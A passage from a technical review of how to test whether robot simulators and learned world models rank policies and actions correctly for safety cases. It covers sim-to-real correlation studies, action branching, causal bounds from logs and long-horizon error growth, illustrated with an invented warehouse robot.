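*POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, combined this with scenes reconstructed from video. A user films a room for a few minutes. Software then uses Gaussian splatting to make realistic images from the video, and also makes solid shapes for a physics engine. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The researchers built copies of six real scenes and tested five policies in them with the DROID set-up, a Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and another beside the arm. Each policy had 20 real trials per scene, making 600 across the five policies, and people scored how much of the task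 the policy completed in each.

The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. This is more reassuring than a high pooled correlation, because SIMPLER's errors cancelled out only when the tasks were combined. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a larger collection of real-world comparisons, but only four policies appeared in both. With so few policies, Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to almost 1.

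Jain and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their result by repeatedly resampling the trials, keeping the same five policies each time. Their estimate therefore accounts for luck within the trials, but it doesn't show how well the simulator would rank a sixth policy. Four of the five are π policies from Physical Intelligence, a company where three of the researchers work. The fifth, whose background differs most from the others, was built on PaliGemma, a general vision-language model. The simulator underrated it relative to the other four. The researchers suspect this happened because PaliGemma had not learned from robot data.

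Before the extra training, the simulated scores were too inaccurate to rank the policies. The researchers collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and trained each policy for 1,000 more steps, mixing one simulated example with every nine from its original data. A few hundred steps were enough to help considerably, but too many worsened the agreement with real trials, probably because the policies adapted too closely to the simulated scenes.

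*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found the same pattern with REALM. Extra training raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and lowered the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies became less sensitive to changes such as new wording, and their pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training. The best number is hard to know in advance. Identifying it here relied on comparison with real results, and a developer would need some too.

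The extra training is a bigger problem for a safety case than for research. Jain and colleagues tested the adapted policies in simulation but the original ones in reality, so the simulated evidence is about a slightly different network from the one the robot will use. If the original warehouse policy sometimes accelerates towards reflective vests, and training on simulated demonstrations happens to remove this behaviour, the simulated tests would miss a fault that the deployed robot still has. Good agreement on success rates makes this less likely for common behaviour, but it is weak evidence about rare faults.

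The POLARIS experiments also suggest that, for these tasks, a simulator's visual accuracy matters more than its physical accuracy. In tests that separated the two, differences in appearance caused most of the error. When the researchers varied the friction and mass of objects by up to 20 percent and the arm's control settings by up to 10 percent, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. This is reassuring for simulations of arms that lift rigid objects, but less relevant to the warehouse robot, whose braking falls by 75 percent on a wet floor.

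### Ranking policies inside a generated video

Learned world models have produced both very good and very poor rankings. In the best-known positive result, Google DeepMind accurately ranked eight policy versions in its Veo simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski and colleagues used a two-armed robot, ALOHA 2, and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. They varied the scene and instruction to make 80 combinations, and people judged both the generated videos and the real attempts. The whole project involved more than 1,600 real trials.

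They then tested whether the ranking held in unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the same scenes in reality. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least and new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success across the changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Because there were so few kinds of change, the correct order is more informative than the correlation.

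The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often went for a more familiar banana instead. Comparing policies was harder with new objects, because all five did badly and there was little difference to detect.

Google DeepMind tested its own simulator on its own policies, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the results. The eight policies are all variants of one model. For the basic ranking, the tasks and scenes also resembled the data used to train both the policies and the simulator. The result supports using this simulator to compare successive versions of this model, which is a common need, but it does not show that the simulator could rank another company's policy.

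A learned simulator can do worse in independent tests. According to Choromanski and colleagues, two earlier ones, WorldGym and Ctrl-World, gave useful estimates of success on tasks like those in their training data. But when Jain and colleagues ran their five policies in Ctrl-World with more varied scenes, it often produced spurious or distorted objects when the gripper made contact. People had trouble judging the videos at all, and the simulator clearly misranked some policies, with an MMRV of 0.23.

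Failures in older hand-built simulators can be harder to notice. The same team trained the five policies for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and ran each one 4,500 times. Almost all scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. So many runs made each score precise, but the tasks were too easy, or too unlike the real ones, to separate the policies. LIBERO's results would still look better in a safety case than those of any other simulator in the comparison.

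### Success that includes collisions

None of these studies ranks policies by injuries or by how hard the robot hits things, and some of their scoring rules leave such events out. In the navigation experiment, Kadian and colleagues ended a run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, so a robot could hit obstacles dozens of times and still count as successful. In the AutoEval system, many trials ended in a motor failure because the arm had struck its surroundings too hard. The system reran those trials and reported only the ones without a motor failure. This is a reasonable way to measure skill at the task, but it means that a violent policy and a gentle one can get the same score, in real trials as well as simulated ones.

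Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour by one policy, and some of what they found in simulation also happened in reality. But they did not test whether the simulator correctly ranked two policies by how dangerous they were. That would be hard to test with so few trials anyway, since even 1,600 real trials without harm would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 500.

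Results from real trials can also drift during testing. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues tested the same policy nine times in a row on the same drawer, with 50 trials in each round. The success rate stayed within about 10 points for the first seven rounds, then fell after about eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors. They now let the arm rest for 20 minutes every six hours. If they had tested one policy in the morning and another in the evening, overheating could have determined which ranked higher. If so, a simulator that left out motor temperature would have ranked the policies correctly despite disagreeing with the real trials, but it would have missed a fault that matters to anyone who plans to run the robot all day.

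## Which tests check a simulator's response to individual actions?

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about single actions, as in the washing bay example, so researchers have developed tests of individual actions or decisions. Most of these tests only check whether the simulator responds to actions, or rule out predictions that are clearly wrong. The most direct way to check whether a simulator ranks two actions correctly is to try both from the same starting point on a real robot and compare the results with the simulator's.

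The simulator trained on the warehouse operators' log predicts slips on 1 percent of fast trips and 4 percent of slow ones, but the true rates are 4.8 and 1.2 percent. This makes it a useful test case, because a test of action ranking should detect that it ranks fast trips as safer than slow ones when the reverse is true.

### Following a command

In the simplest test, an engineer commands a manoeuvre, such as a left turn, and generates a rollout. The engineer then recovers the simulated vehicle's path from the video and checks whether it followed the command. If the vehicle drives straight on, the simulator can't show whether turning left was safe.

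In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two world models for driving, Vista and Epona, as part of a proposed ladder of requirements for simulators. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with 50 clips for each of eight manoeuvres. For each clip, they gave the model a path to follow, and it generated a video. A separate network then identified the manoeuvre in the video and estimated the car's path.

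They also measured how realistic the videos were, using *Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD), the standard score for generated video. A video-recognition network turns each clip into a list of numbers that describe its appearance and motion. FVD compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for real clips ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

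Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower score is better. The formula doesn't include actions, so a model that responded to every left-turn command by turning right, and vice versa, could get the same FVD as one that followed the commands.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
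| Commanded manoeuvres carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Runs that end within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested time with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

A developer who chose by video quality would pick Vista, but Epona carried out the commands much more often. Random guessing would score 12.5 percent. The two models' FVD scores differ by only about 5 percent, so the evidence that Vista's videos are more realistic comes mainly from the motion-sensitive version of FVD. Epona did slightly better on another realism score, which compares the paths driven instead of the images. Comparing two models shows that realism and command-following can favor different models, but Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how often this happens.

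Epona was almost always right on curves and at constant speed, but both models were poor at starting and stopping. This is a serious weakness for safety testing because stopping includes emergency braking. The last row of the table shows that Vista's average error exceeded the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane, soon after 1.6 seconds. This is also worrying because even hard braking from 50 kilometres an hour takes about 2 seconds.

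In the test by Oefinger and colleagues, a model passes if it carries out commands significantly more often than chance, so Vista passes despite performing the wrong manoeuvre in two thirds of the clips. They accept that a pass shows only that the simulated world responds to actions, not that it responds as the real world would.

Even a perfect score could be misleading, because the test compares the simulated path with the command, not with what a real vehicle would do. For example, a real warehouse robot told to stop within 1 metre might need 4 metres on a wet floor. A simulator whose robot stopped within 1 metre would get a perfect score but miss a collision with anything in the next 3 metres. The simulator with the reversed slip rates would also pass, as long as its robot drove fast or slowly as commanded.

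### Branching from one starting point

In *action branching*, an engineer starts several simulator rollouts from the same state, gives each a different action, and checks whether the outcomes differ as they do in a trusted reference. The engineer chooses the actions, so an operator's hidden reasons for choosing an action can't distort the comparison. The reference can be a real robot or, much more cheaply, a physics-based simulator, which a program can repeatedly reset to exactly the same state.

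*WorldSimProbe* uses physics-based simulators as the reference for six learned world models of robot arms. In one test, the researchers take a successful sequence of commands and make two altered copies, one with a small change and one with a larger change to the same component. They run all three versions in the physics simulator and in the world model. If $D$ is the average squared difference between two videos, the test compares the ratio

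$$r = \frac{D(\text{original, small change})}{D(\text{original, large change})}$$

in the world model with the same ratio in the physics simulator. A world model gets 100 points if the ratios are equal. If the physics simulator's ratio is 0.25 and the world model's is 0.5, it gets 67. The six models averaged between 33 and 77, depending on the model and the reference simulator.

Because this ratio cancels any weakness that affects both responses equally, a model that responded to every change at a tenth of the proper strength would still get 100 points. A case study on stacking cubes tested the strength of the response more directly. The researchers increased the disturbance to the commands until the task failed and kept failing. In the physics simulator, this took a disturbance of 0.05. The world model LingBot-VA kept showing success up to 0.374, about seven times as large, and Cosmos-3-Nano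 up to 1.78, about 36 times as large. A developer who relied on either model would greatly overestimate the errors the robot can tolerate.

A simulator that underestimates the effect of changing an action can also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres a second on a dry floor, with a worker 1.5 metres ahead. Gentle braking stops the robot in 2 metres, and full braking stops it in 1. The simulator predicts gentle braking correctly but shows only a fifth of the improvement from full braking, so it predicts a stop in 1.8 metres. It still ranks full braking above gentle braking, but it predicts that the robot will hit the worker either way. It therefore ranks turning into the side aisle as safer, even though turning may drop crates and full braking would harm nobody.

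*Unfamiliar actions.* World models may learn what usually happens in a scene instead of what an action does. To test for this, the researchers recorded commands for one task and ran them in the scene of another. The more the commands differed from those usual for the scene, the less accurately the six models reproduced the arm's motion. All six also reproduced the movements of a well-trained policy better than those of an early version of the same policy, by 11 to 16 points out of 100. When a simulator's error depends on the policy in this way, it can rank policies in the wrong order.

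In another test, the arm went through the motions of grasping an object while the gripper stayed open, so the object should not have moved. On average, the models passed only 38.6 percent of these cases. In all 50 contact errors that were examined closely, the model showed an interaction that had not happened, rather than missing a real one. Errors of this kind make a policy look more successful than it is.

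### Who judges the rollout?

Human and automated assessments of whether a rollout followed its action can differ widely. For *WorldSimProbe*, three people rated 750 rollouts from the six models by comparing each with the matching video from the physics simulator. A third of the rollouts used expert commands, and the other 500, which were harder to assess, used commands from an early policy or from a different task. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, classified 91.7 percent of these 500 as following the action, compared with 42.2 percent in the human ratings.

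The automatic judge therefore passed at least 247 rollouts that people rejected. The human figure is slightly uncertain because the paper defines a passing rating as 3 or more in one place and as more than 3 in another. On expert commands, the judge and the people agreed 88 percent of the time. A developer who checked the judge only on familiar actions would conclude that it was reliable and then use it on the actions where it fails.

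A simpler automatic measure compares how the pixels of the robot's arm move in the two videos. On the harder rollouts, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.75, compared with only 0.28 for a network that infers the robot's commands from video. The network's errors were three to six times larger on the harder commands than on expert ones, even when the video was correct.

This is a reason for some caution about the Vista and Epona results, which also depend on a network that recovers actions from video. When Oefinger and colleagues tested their network on real drives, its estimated paths were off by 0.77 metres on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish errors of 4.56 and 2.35 metres, but the network may be less accurate on distorted, generated video.

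### When the images hide the effect

Comparing images can also miss an action's effect. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) built a two-dimensional world of soft objects made of particles, copied its complete state, applied different pushes to the copies and compared the results. After one step, the two images were identical in 41.5 percent of 3,000 pairs, although the particles had moved differently. After five steps, the images were still identical in about a third of pairs.

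No test based on those images could show whether a model had learned the difference between the pushes. The same problem arises in the warehouse, where a robot that has just begun to brake looks the same on a wet floor as on a dry one. Engineers who use branching should therefore measure physical outcomes, such as stopping distance, and continue each run until the outcome is clear.

The model responded weakly even in the 579 pairs where Subramanian found the most visible differences, so hidden effects don't fully explain the weak response. Measured in the compressed image descriptions the model worked with, the predicted change was typically about 7 percent as large as the correct one in one training run and 15 percent in another (0.5 and 2.2 percent when the changes are squared). The model reacted much more strongly to an equally large change in the starting scene, so it was able to respond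 to changes in its input but responded little to the action.

The usual measure of accuracy, average prediction error, would not have revealed this. When Subramanian gave the model an action from a different recording at moments when the command changed, that error changed by less than 0.04 percent. A model can evidently predict the next moment quite well by continuing the current motion. The result comes from a small model in a toy world where most pushes had tiny effects, so ignoring them added little to its training error. The study also didn't test whether the model's responses were in the right direction, which is necessary for ranking actions correctly.

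### Branching on a real robot

Branching is harder with a real robot because nobody can restore the starting conditions exactly. Water dries, crates shift and motors warm up. Engineers have to repeat each action many times from nearly the same start, and vary the order so that motor warming affects all the actions equally.

The hidden conditions also have to occur about as often in the tests as in normal use. If the engineers tested the warehouse robot only on a clean, dry floor, they would measure slip rates of 1 percent at high speed and 0.5 percent at low speed. They would correctly find that driving slowly is safer but would underestimate the danger of driving fast almost fivefold. With the usual mix of wet and dry floors, about 350 trips at each speed would probably show that the simulator ranks the speeds in the wrong order.

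### Proving a simulator wrong with old logs

Many developers have years of logs but can't run dangerous experiments. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, by Cornish and colleagues, describes how to use such logs to prove that a digital twin (a simulator of a particular real system) is wrong. Logs affected by hidden causes can't give the true effect of an action, but they can set limits on it.

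Suppose the warehouse robot had driven fast on every trip in the log. On the trips where the operators really did drive fast, the results would have been the same. On the other trips, nobody knows what would have happened, but at best none would have ended in a slip and at worst all would. For any action $a$, this gives

$$P(\text{slip}, a) \;\le\; P(\text{slip} \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(\text{slip}, a) + P(\text{not } a),$$

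where $P(\text{slip}, a)$ is the share of all trips on which the operators chose $a$ and the robot slipped.

The log has 100,000 trips. The operators drove fast on 80,000 of them and slipped on 800 of those. If they had driven fast on the other 20,000 trips too, anywhere from none to all of those trips could have had slips. Driving fast every time would therefore have caused between 800 and 20,800 slips, a rate of 0.8 to 20.8 percent. The same calculation for slow driving gives 0.8 to 80.8 percent. A simulator that predicts a slip rate of 0.5 percent for fast driving must be wrong about these trips, whatever the operators could see when they chose their speed. With 800 recorded slips, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

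But the simulator with the reversed ranking passes, because its predictions of 1 percent for fast driving and 4 percent for slow driving both lie within the limits. More data of the same kind would not help, because the width of the range depends on how often the operators chose the other speed.

These limits alone can never establish which of two actions is safer. The upper limit for slow driving counts every fast trip as a slip, while the lower limit for fast driving counts only the fast trips that actually ended in a slip. The first number can't be smaller than the second, so the two ranges always overlap. The method can refute a predicted rate, or a predicted difference that is too large, but not a predicted ranking by itself.

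If the engineers are confident that the operators slowed down on the more dangerous trips, they can narrow the ranges. Fast driving would then have caused slips on at least 1 percent of the trips where the operators drove slowly, and slow driving would have caused slips on at most 4 percent of the trips where they drove fast. The ranges become 1 to 20.8 percent for fast driving and 0.8 to 4 percent for slow driving. The faulty simulator's predictions are now at the edge of both ranges, which should make the engineers suspicious but still doesn't prove the simulator wrong.

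The limits are much further apart for sequences of actions. If the operators chose the tested action 80 percent of the time at each of ten steps, independently of their choices at other steps, only 11 percent of the recorded runs would match the whole sequence, and the range would be 89 percentage points wide. This test works best for single decisions that the operators usually made the same way.

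### Searching for the simulator's worst errors

Engineers who choose test actions by hand may miss the ones that the simulator gets most wrong. Dann and colleagues automate the search. They describe it as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for the policy with the largest gap between real and simulated value:

$$\min_{\hat M} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \right|,$$

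where $M$ is the real world, $\hat M$ is the simulator and $V_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$.

It would be impossible to try every policy, so the second player trains one by trial and error. The policy acts in the real world and receives a reward whenever the simulator's prediction of the next state is wrong, with a larger reward for a larger error. It gradually learns to steer the robot into the situations that the simulator predicts worst. Dann and colleagues prove that

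$$\max_\pi \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \right| \;\le\; \gamma L \, E^*,$$

where $E^*$ is the largest total error that any policy can collect, $L$ limits how sharply value changes from one state to a nearby one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If even the best error-seeking policy finds little error, the simulator must be nearly right about the value of every policy. The search therefore tests the order of policies only indirectly, through errors in their values.

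A large total error is less informative, because it may come from details that don't affect any outcome, such as television static. A small total is reassuring only if the search was thorough, since a badly trained policy may have missed the errors.

The researchers first tried the method in a small navigation task with a wall, a narrow gap and a strong wind in front of the gap. Their initial data contained few examples from the gap, and the simulator modelled the wind there incorrectly. The search found this region, collected more data there and corrected the simulator.

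They then compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated control tasks. Its prediction errors were 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller in sensitive situations, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. In a pendulum task, its average error was higher than with ordinary training (0.076 against 0.055), but its error in sensitive situations was less than half that of ordinary training (0.081 against 0.178). A developer who compared only average errors would therefore have chosen the simulator that was less accurate in sensitive situations. However, ordinary training used only the initial data, in which they had deliberately under-represented those situations, so some of the improvement may come from better data rather than from the game.

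Another experiment was fairer because both methods could take a million steps in the target environment. New policies trained entirely inside the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks with the new method, but failed on three with ordinary training.

All these experiments used another simulator in place of the real world. On a physical robot that acts ten times a second, a million steps would take about 28 hours, and the search is designed to send the robot where its behaviour is hardest to predict. In the warehouse, the search would probably reveal that the simulator is badly wrong about driving fast, but only by making the robot slip many times. The engineers would need an empty aisle, and perhaps dummies in place of workers.

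### Braking for the right reason

A simulator might predict the effects of every action correctly and still give misleading results, because the policy may respond to different cues in simulated images than in real ones. Suppose a real robot brakes because its camera shows a worker. In simulation, it brakes at the same moment because of an unnaturally sharp shadow under the worker's feet. The braking matches, but the simulated runs are not good evidence that the robot recognises people.

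*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) explains that a network sensitive to small changes can give different outputs for two almost identical images, so a realistic simulated image may not produce the same output as a real one. Even similar activity inside the network does not guarantee the same output.

In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) test whether a network relies on similar parts of a real photograph and a synthetic copy of the same scene. For each image, a program searches for the smallest change that would alter the network's output and marks the parts it had to change. The researchers reduce each set of marks to a grid of 16 by 16 squares and calculate the average squared difference between the two grids. A small difference means that the network relied on similar parts of both images.

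The researchers used 2,126 pairs from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives frame by frame. Across three networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable road and the lane lines, the method revealed differences that comparing outputs had missed. The researchers also used it to tune an image generator, and reported that the generator's images then matched the real ones better in both evidence and appearance.

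In a follow-up, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team retrained ten image generators and this time found no advantage from tuning. The main argument was better supported, because similarity in appearance or outputs was only weakly and inconsistently associated with similarity in evidence for all three networks. The method also detected a misleading cue that the researchers had planted and that a comparison of outputs had missed.

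This test has no natural pass mark. The first study set its threshold so that 90 or 95 percent of the calibration pairs would pass, but a threshold could be set that way even for a very poor simulator. The search for the smallest change is also noisy, and Safaei and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a safety certificate.

The test works best when the simulator copies a real scene, because if engineers add a pedestrian, they have no matching photograph. The test also doesn't check what happens after the robot acts. A driving simulator that models braking completely wrong could pass, and so could the warehouse simulator, because the water is invisible in both the real and the simulated images.

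### Choosing between the tests

The tests differ greatly in cost, and the cheaper ones would not catch the faulty warehouse simulator.

| Test | Real data required | Main cost | What it tests | Catches the faulty warehouse simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action following | Recorded starting scenes | Computing, and a reliable way to recover actions from video | Responsiveness | No |
| Branching against a physics simulator | None for the comparison itself | Computing | Responsiveness, and order if the physics is right | Only if the physics simulator includes the water |
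| Branching on a real robot | Repeated trials of each action | Robot time and some danger | Order | Yes, with about 350 trips at each speed |
| Limits from old logs | Existing logs | Very little | Predicted rates, but not order | No |
| Adversarial search | New trials that the search selects | The most robot time and danger | Errors in value, and order indirectly | Probably |
| Decision evidence | Real images with synthetic copies | Building the copies, and computing | Reasons for a decision | No |

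Developers should start with tests that don't put a robot at risk, because real trials are of little use if the simulator's predictions don't change with the commands it is given. Real trials should then cover the pairs of actions that matter most to the safety case, such as braking and turning with a person close by. Some of these trials need very few runs. For example, a handful of stops on a wet floor would show that the robot needs 4 metres to stop rather than 1.

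## What happens to validation when effects appear long after the action?

A one-minute test cannot reveal a fault that takes an hour to appear. Longer tests help less than one might expect, for three reasons. Small prediction errors compound over a rollout. Past actions have lasting effects through hidden states, such as heat and wear, that the current observation does not show. And a log of fixed length contains fewer independent examples as the period of interest gets longer. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

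### A gripper that drops things an hour later

Suppose a robot arm sorts parcels with a rubber-padded gripper. Fast work produces heat that takes about an hour to soak into the pads and make them slippery. In this invented example, the gripper drops items in 2 percent of cycles after an hour of fast work and in 0.2 percent after an hour of slow work, regardless of its current speed. To avoid confounding, engineers toss a coin every hour to set the speed. The arm pauses for two minutes between hours while staff change the bins.

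| Drop rate | Working fast now | Working slowly now |
|---|---|---|
| Fast in the previous hour | 2% | 2% |
| Slow in the previous hour | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average over the log | 1.1% | 1.1% |

An engineer who cuts this log into one-minute windows finds an average drop rate of 1.1 percent at both speeds. A simulator that matches all the windows therefore predicts 1.1 percent both for a policy that always works fast and for one that always works slowly. After the first hour, the real rates are 2 percent for the fast policy and 0.2 percent for the slow one.

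The data are sound, because the coin toss rules out the confounding that spoiled the wet-floor log. The simulator also correctly predicts that imposing a speed for one minute changes nothing, so it would pass a branching test with one-minute rollouts. Collecting more one-minute windows wouldn't help, because the difference only appears when an engineer compares each hour with the one before.

Real robots have similar faults, such as the probable overheating in the day-long arm trials by Zhou, Atreya and colleagues.

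### Why a short memory scores well

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a predictor can forget almost everything and still be accurate on average. Let $I$ be the mutual information between past and future, which measures how much the whole past helps to predict the whole future. For the best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ observations,

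$$\text{average error} \le \frac{I}{\ell}.$$

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities, measured relative to an ideal predictor that uses the entire past. In the proof, if a predictor that uses only a window of recent observations does badly, the next observation must contain information about the past that the window lacked. That observation then enters the window and helps with later predictions. Since the total information is limited to $I$, bad predictions can't continue for long.

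The bound doesn't depend on how long ago the important events happened. For a process with two hidden states, such as hot and cool, $I$ is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a window of 100 observations brings the average error below 0.007, whether each state lasts a minute or a year. In the gripper example, a simulator that ignores heat has an average error of only 0.004 on this scale, because nearly every cycle ends without a drop.

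Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a poor measure where long-range dependence matters. They suggest scoring a model only at selected moments. For the gripper, those would be the cycles after an hour of fast work, when the simulator predicts a rate of 1.1 percent and the real rate is 2 percent.

Designers of world models have an incentive to keep memory short. *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presented UniSim, an early video simulator that received only a few past frames. If someone put an apple in a drawer and the frames showing this had dropped out of memory, the apple could be missing when the drawer was reopened. Using first-person videos of people, the researchers compared four recent frames with four spread further into the past. The recent frames scored better on Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of realism (211 against 237,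 where lower is better). A designer who relied on this score would choose the version more likely to omit the apple.

A longer memory would solve the apple problem, but no amount of video can record a temperature that the camera can't see. Yang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that UniSim is unsuitable for actions with no visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, where two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a simulator trained to predict parcels sorted per hour could discard the pad temperature and lose almost no accuracy at that task.

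### Errors that grow along a rollout

Long rollouts can fail even when there is no hidden state, because errors can build up with every step, as the simulation lemma allows. For example, the driving models Vista and Epona stayed close to the commanded path for only 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, respectively.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines how well short tests predict the long-run accuracy of the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, 50 times per simulated second. Each state consists of 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed. Singh rebuilt the model, checked that the copy matched the released code exactly, and trained it in different ways.

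One method, called teacher forcing, always gives the network the true previous state during training. The other trains it on its own eight-step rollouts, so that training exposes it to its own errors. Singh also compressed some of the trained networks by removing the smallest 30 percent of their weights, and measured how much of their advantage over a forecast of no change remained.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
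|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time ahead | 0.02 s | 0.48 s | 2 s | 7.4 s |
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Advantage kept after removing 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

A developer who tested only one step ahead would choose teacher forcing, which is five times worse after 7.4 seconds. They would also accept the compressed network, which by then predicts less well than assuming that the robot never moves. Among 57 trained simulators, the rank correlation between one-step and 100-step error was −0.50, so the simulators that were best at one step tended to be worse at 100. Eight-step error was much more informative, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with 100-step error across a larger group of 97 simulators that included compressed copies.

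To find out why, Singh started pairs of simulators from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands and measured how fast they drifted apart. A gap that changes at a rate $\lambda$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ seconds. Simulators trained one step ahead had an average rate of +0.61 per second, which makes a small error 3.4 times larger in 2 seconds. Those trained on eight-step rollouts had a rate of −0.43, so small errors shrank. A simulator with a negative rate can still be inaccurate, because it can converge on the wrong answer.

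Damping a simulator's errors may also erase information it needs, though this experiment could not show that. At a rate of −0.43 per second, any small difference in the simulator's internal state shrinks to less than 1 percent of its original size in 11 seconds. This removes errors, but it would also remove a difference that represents how hot the gripper is. A simulator in which every internal difference fades this quickly can't retain the effect of heating for an hour. The ANYmal data contain no such slow variable, so the damping erased nothing needed there. A developer who stabilises a simulator for longer rollouts should check that it still retains the slow variables it needs.

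The simulator's estimate of its uncertainty also became less reliable as it predicted further ahead. The released version contains five predictors, and their disagreement is meant to indicate the likely error. At 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 percent of the time instead of the expected 68 percent. To correct this, engineers would have to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for one-step predictions and by 42 for predictions 368 steps ahead, so a correction based on short tests would be far too small for long ones.

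### Better short predictions, worse policies

Singh next tested whether more accurate simulators produce better walking policies, using a separate robot model in the MuJoCo physics engine as a stand-in for the real robot. The policy released with the original work fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. Singh then trained the released simulator briefly on data from the MuJoCo robot and saved copies at different points. Singh trained two or three new policies inside each of 18 copies and ran them on the MuJoCo robot.

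All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the original simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. On a walking score where standing still gets 0.07 and the released policy gets 0.94, policies from the original simulator scored about 0.6, and most policies from the failed copies scored below 0.15. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, and so did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

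Accuracy may still matter, because the extra training seems to have improved short predictions at the expense of long ones. Only 2 of the 18 copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, and only 2 at 368 steps. But 100-step error did not clearly predict walking either. Its rank correlation with the walking score was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65. Another simulator, trained from scratch on 6 million steps, was more accurate than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps. When Singh ran the released policy inside it, the simulated robot fell in 39 percent of episodes, although it almost never fell under the same policy in MuJoCo.

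Running a trusted policy in each simulator gave the best ranking of the original and its 18 copies. The rank correlation with the walking score was about 0.8. Singh warns that this test may only measure how much a copy differs from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy.

The released recording contains no falls, which helps explain why simulators trained on it alone produced policies that failed. In three such simulators, at most 0.2 percent of episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes. This is probably the audit's most worrying result for a safety case, because the simulated record would look nearly perfect.

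The evidence is seriously limited because it comes from one author, covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no other group has reproduced it. No experiment used a physical robot. The MuJoCo robot itself drifted far from the recorded motion within 100 steps, and the policies had little training. All 18 copies were made from one simulator, and the main planned comparisons between checks were inconclusive. The audit shows that better short-range predictions can accompany worse policies, but not how often this happens.

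Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a similar problem in LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft softly. They trained a world model on 750 human-played games, deliberately including crashes and near misses as well as clean landings, and saved 100 versions of it during training. At each step of the game, a planner used the model to compare hundreds of sequences of 25 actions, then carried out the first action of the best one.

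In one training run, the average score rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the model's error on held-out recordings kept falling. Five of eight runs in one group collapsed. With the same settings and random seed, training collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. The researchers screened 108 summaries of the model and the recorded data, and none predicted collapse better than would be expected by chance after testing so many. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs but close to zero in 12 new ones. The researchers had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that a measure of this kind worked, but they withdrew the claim.

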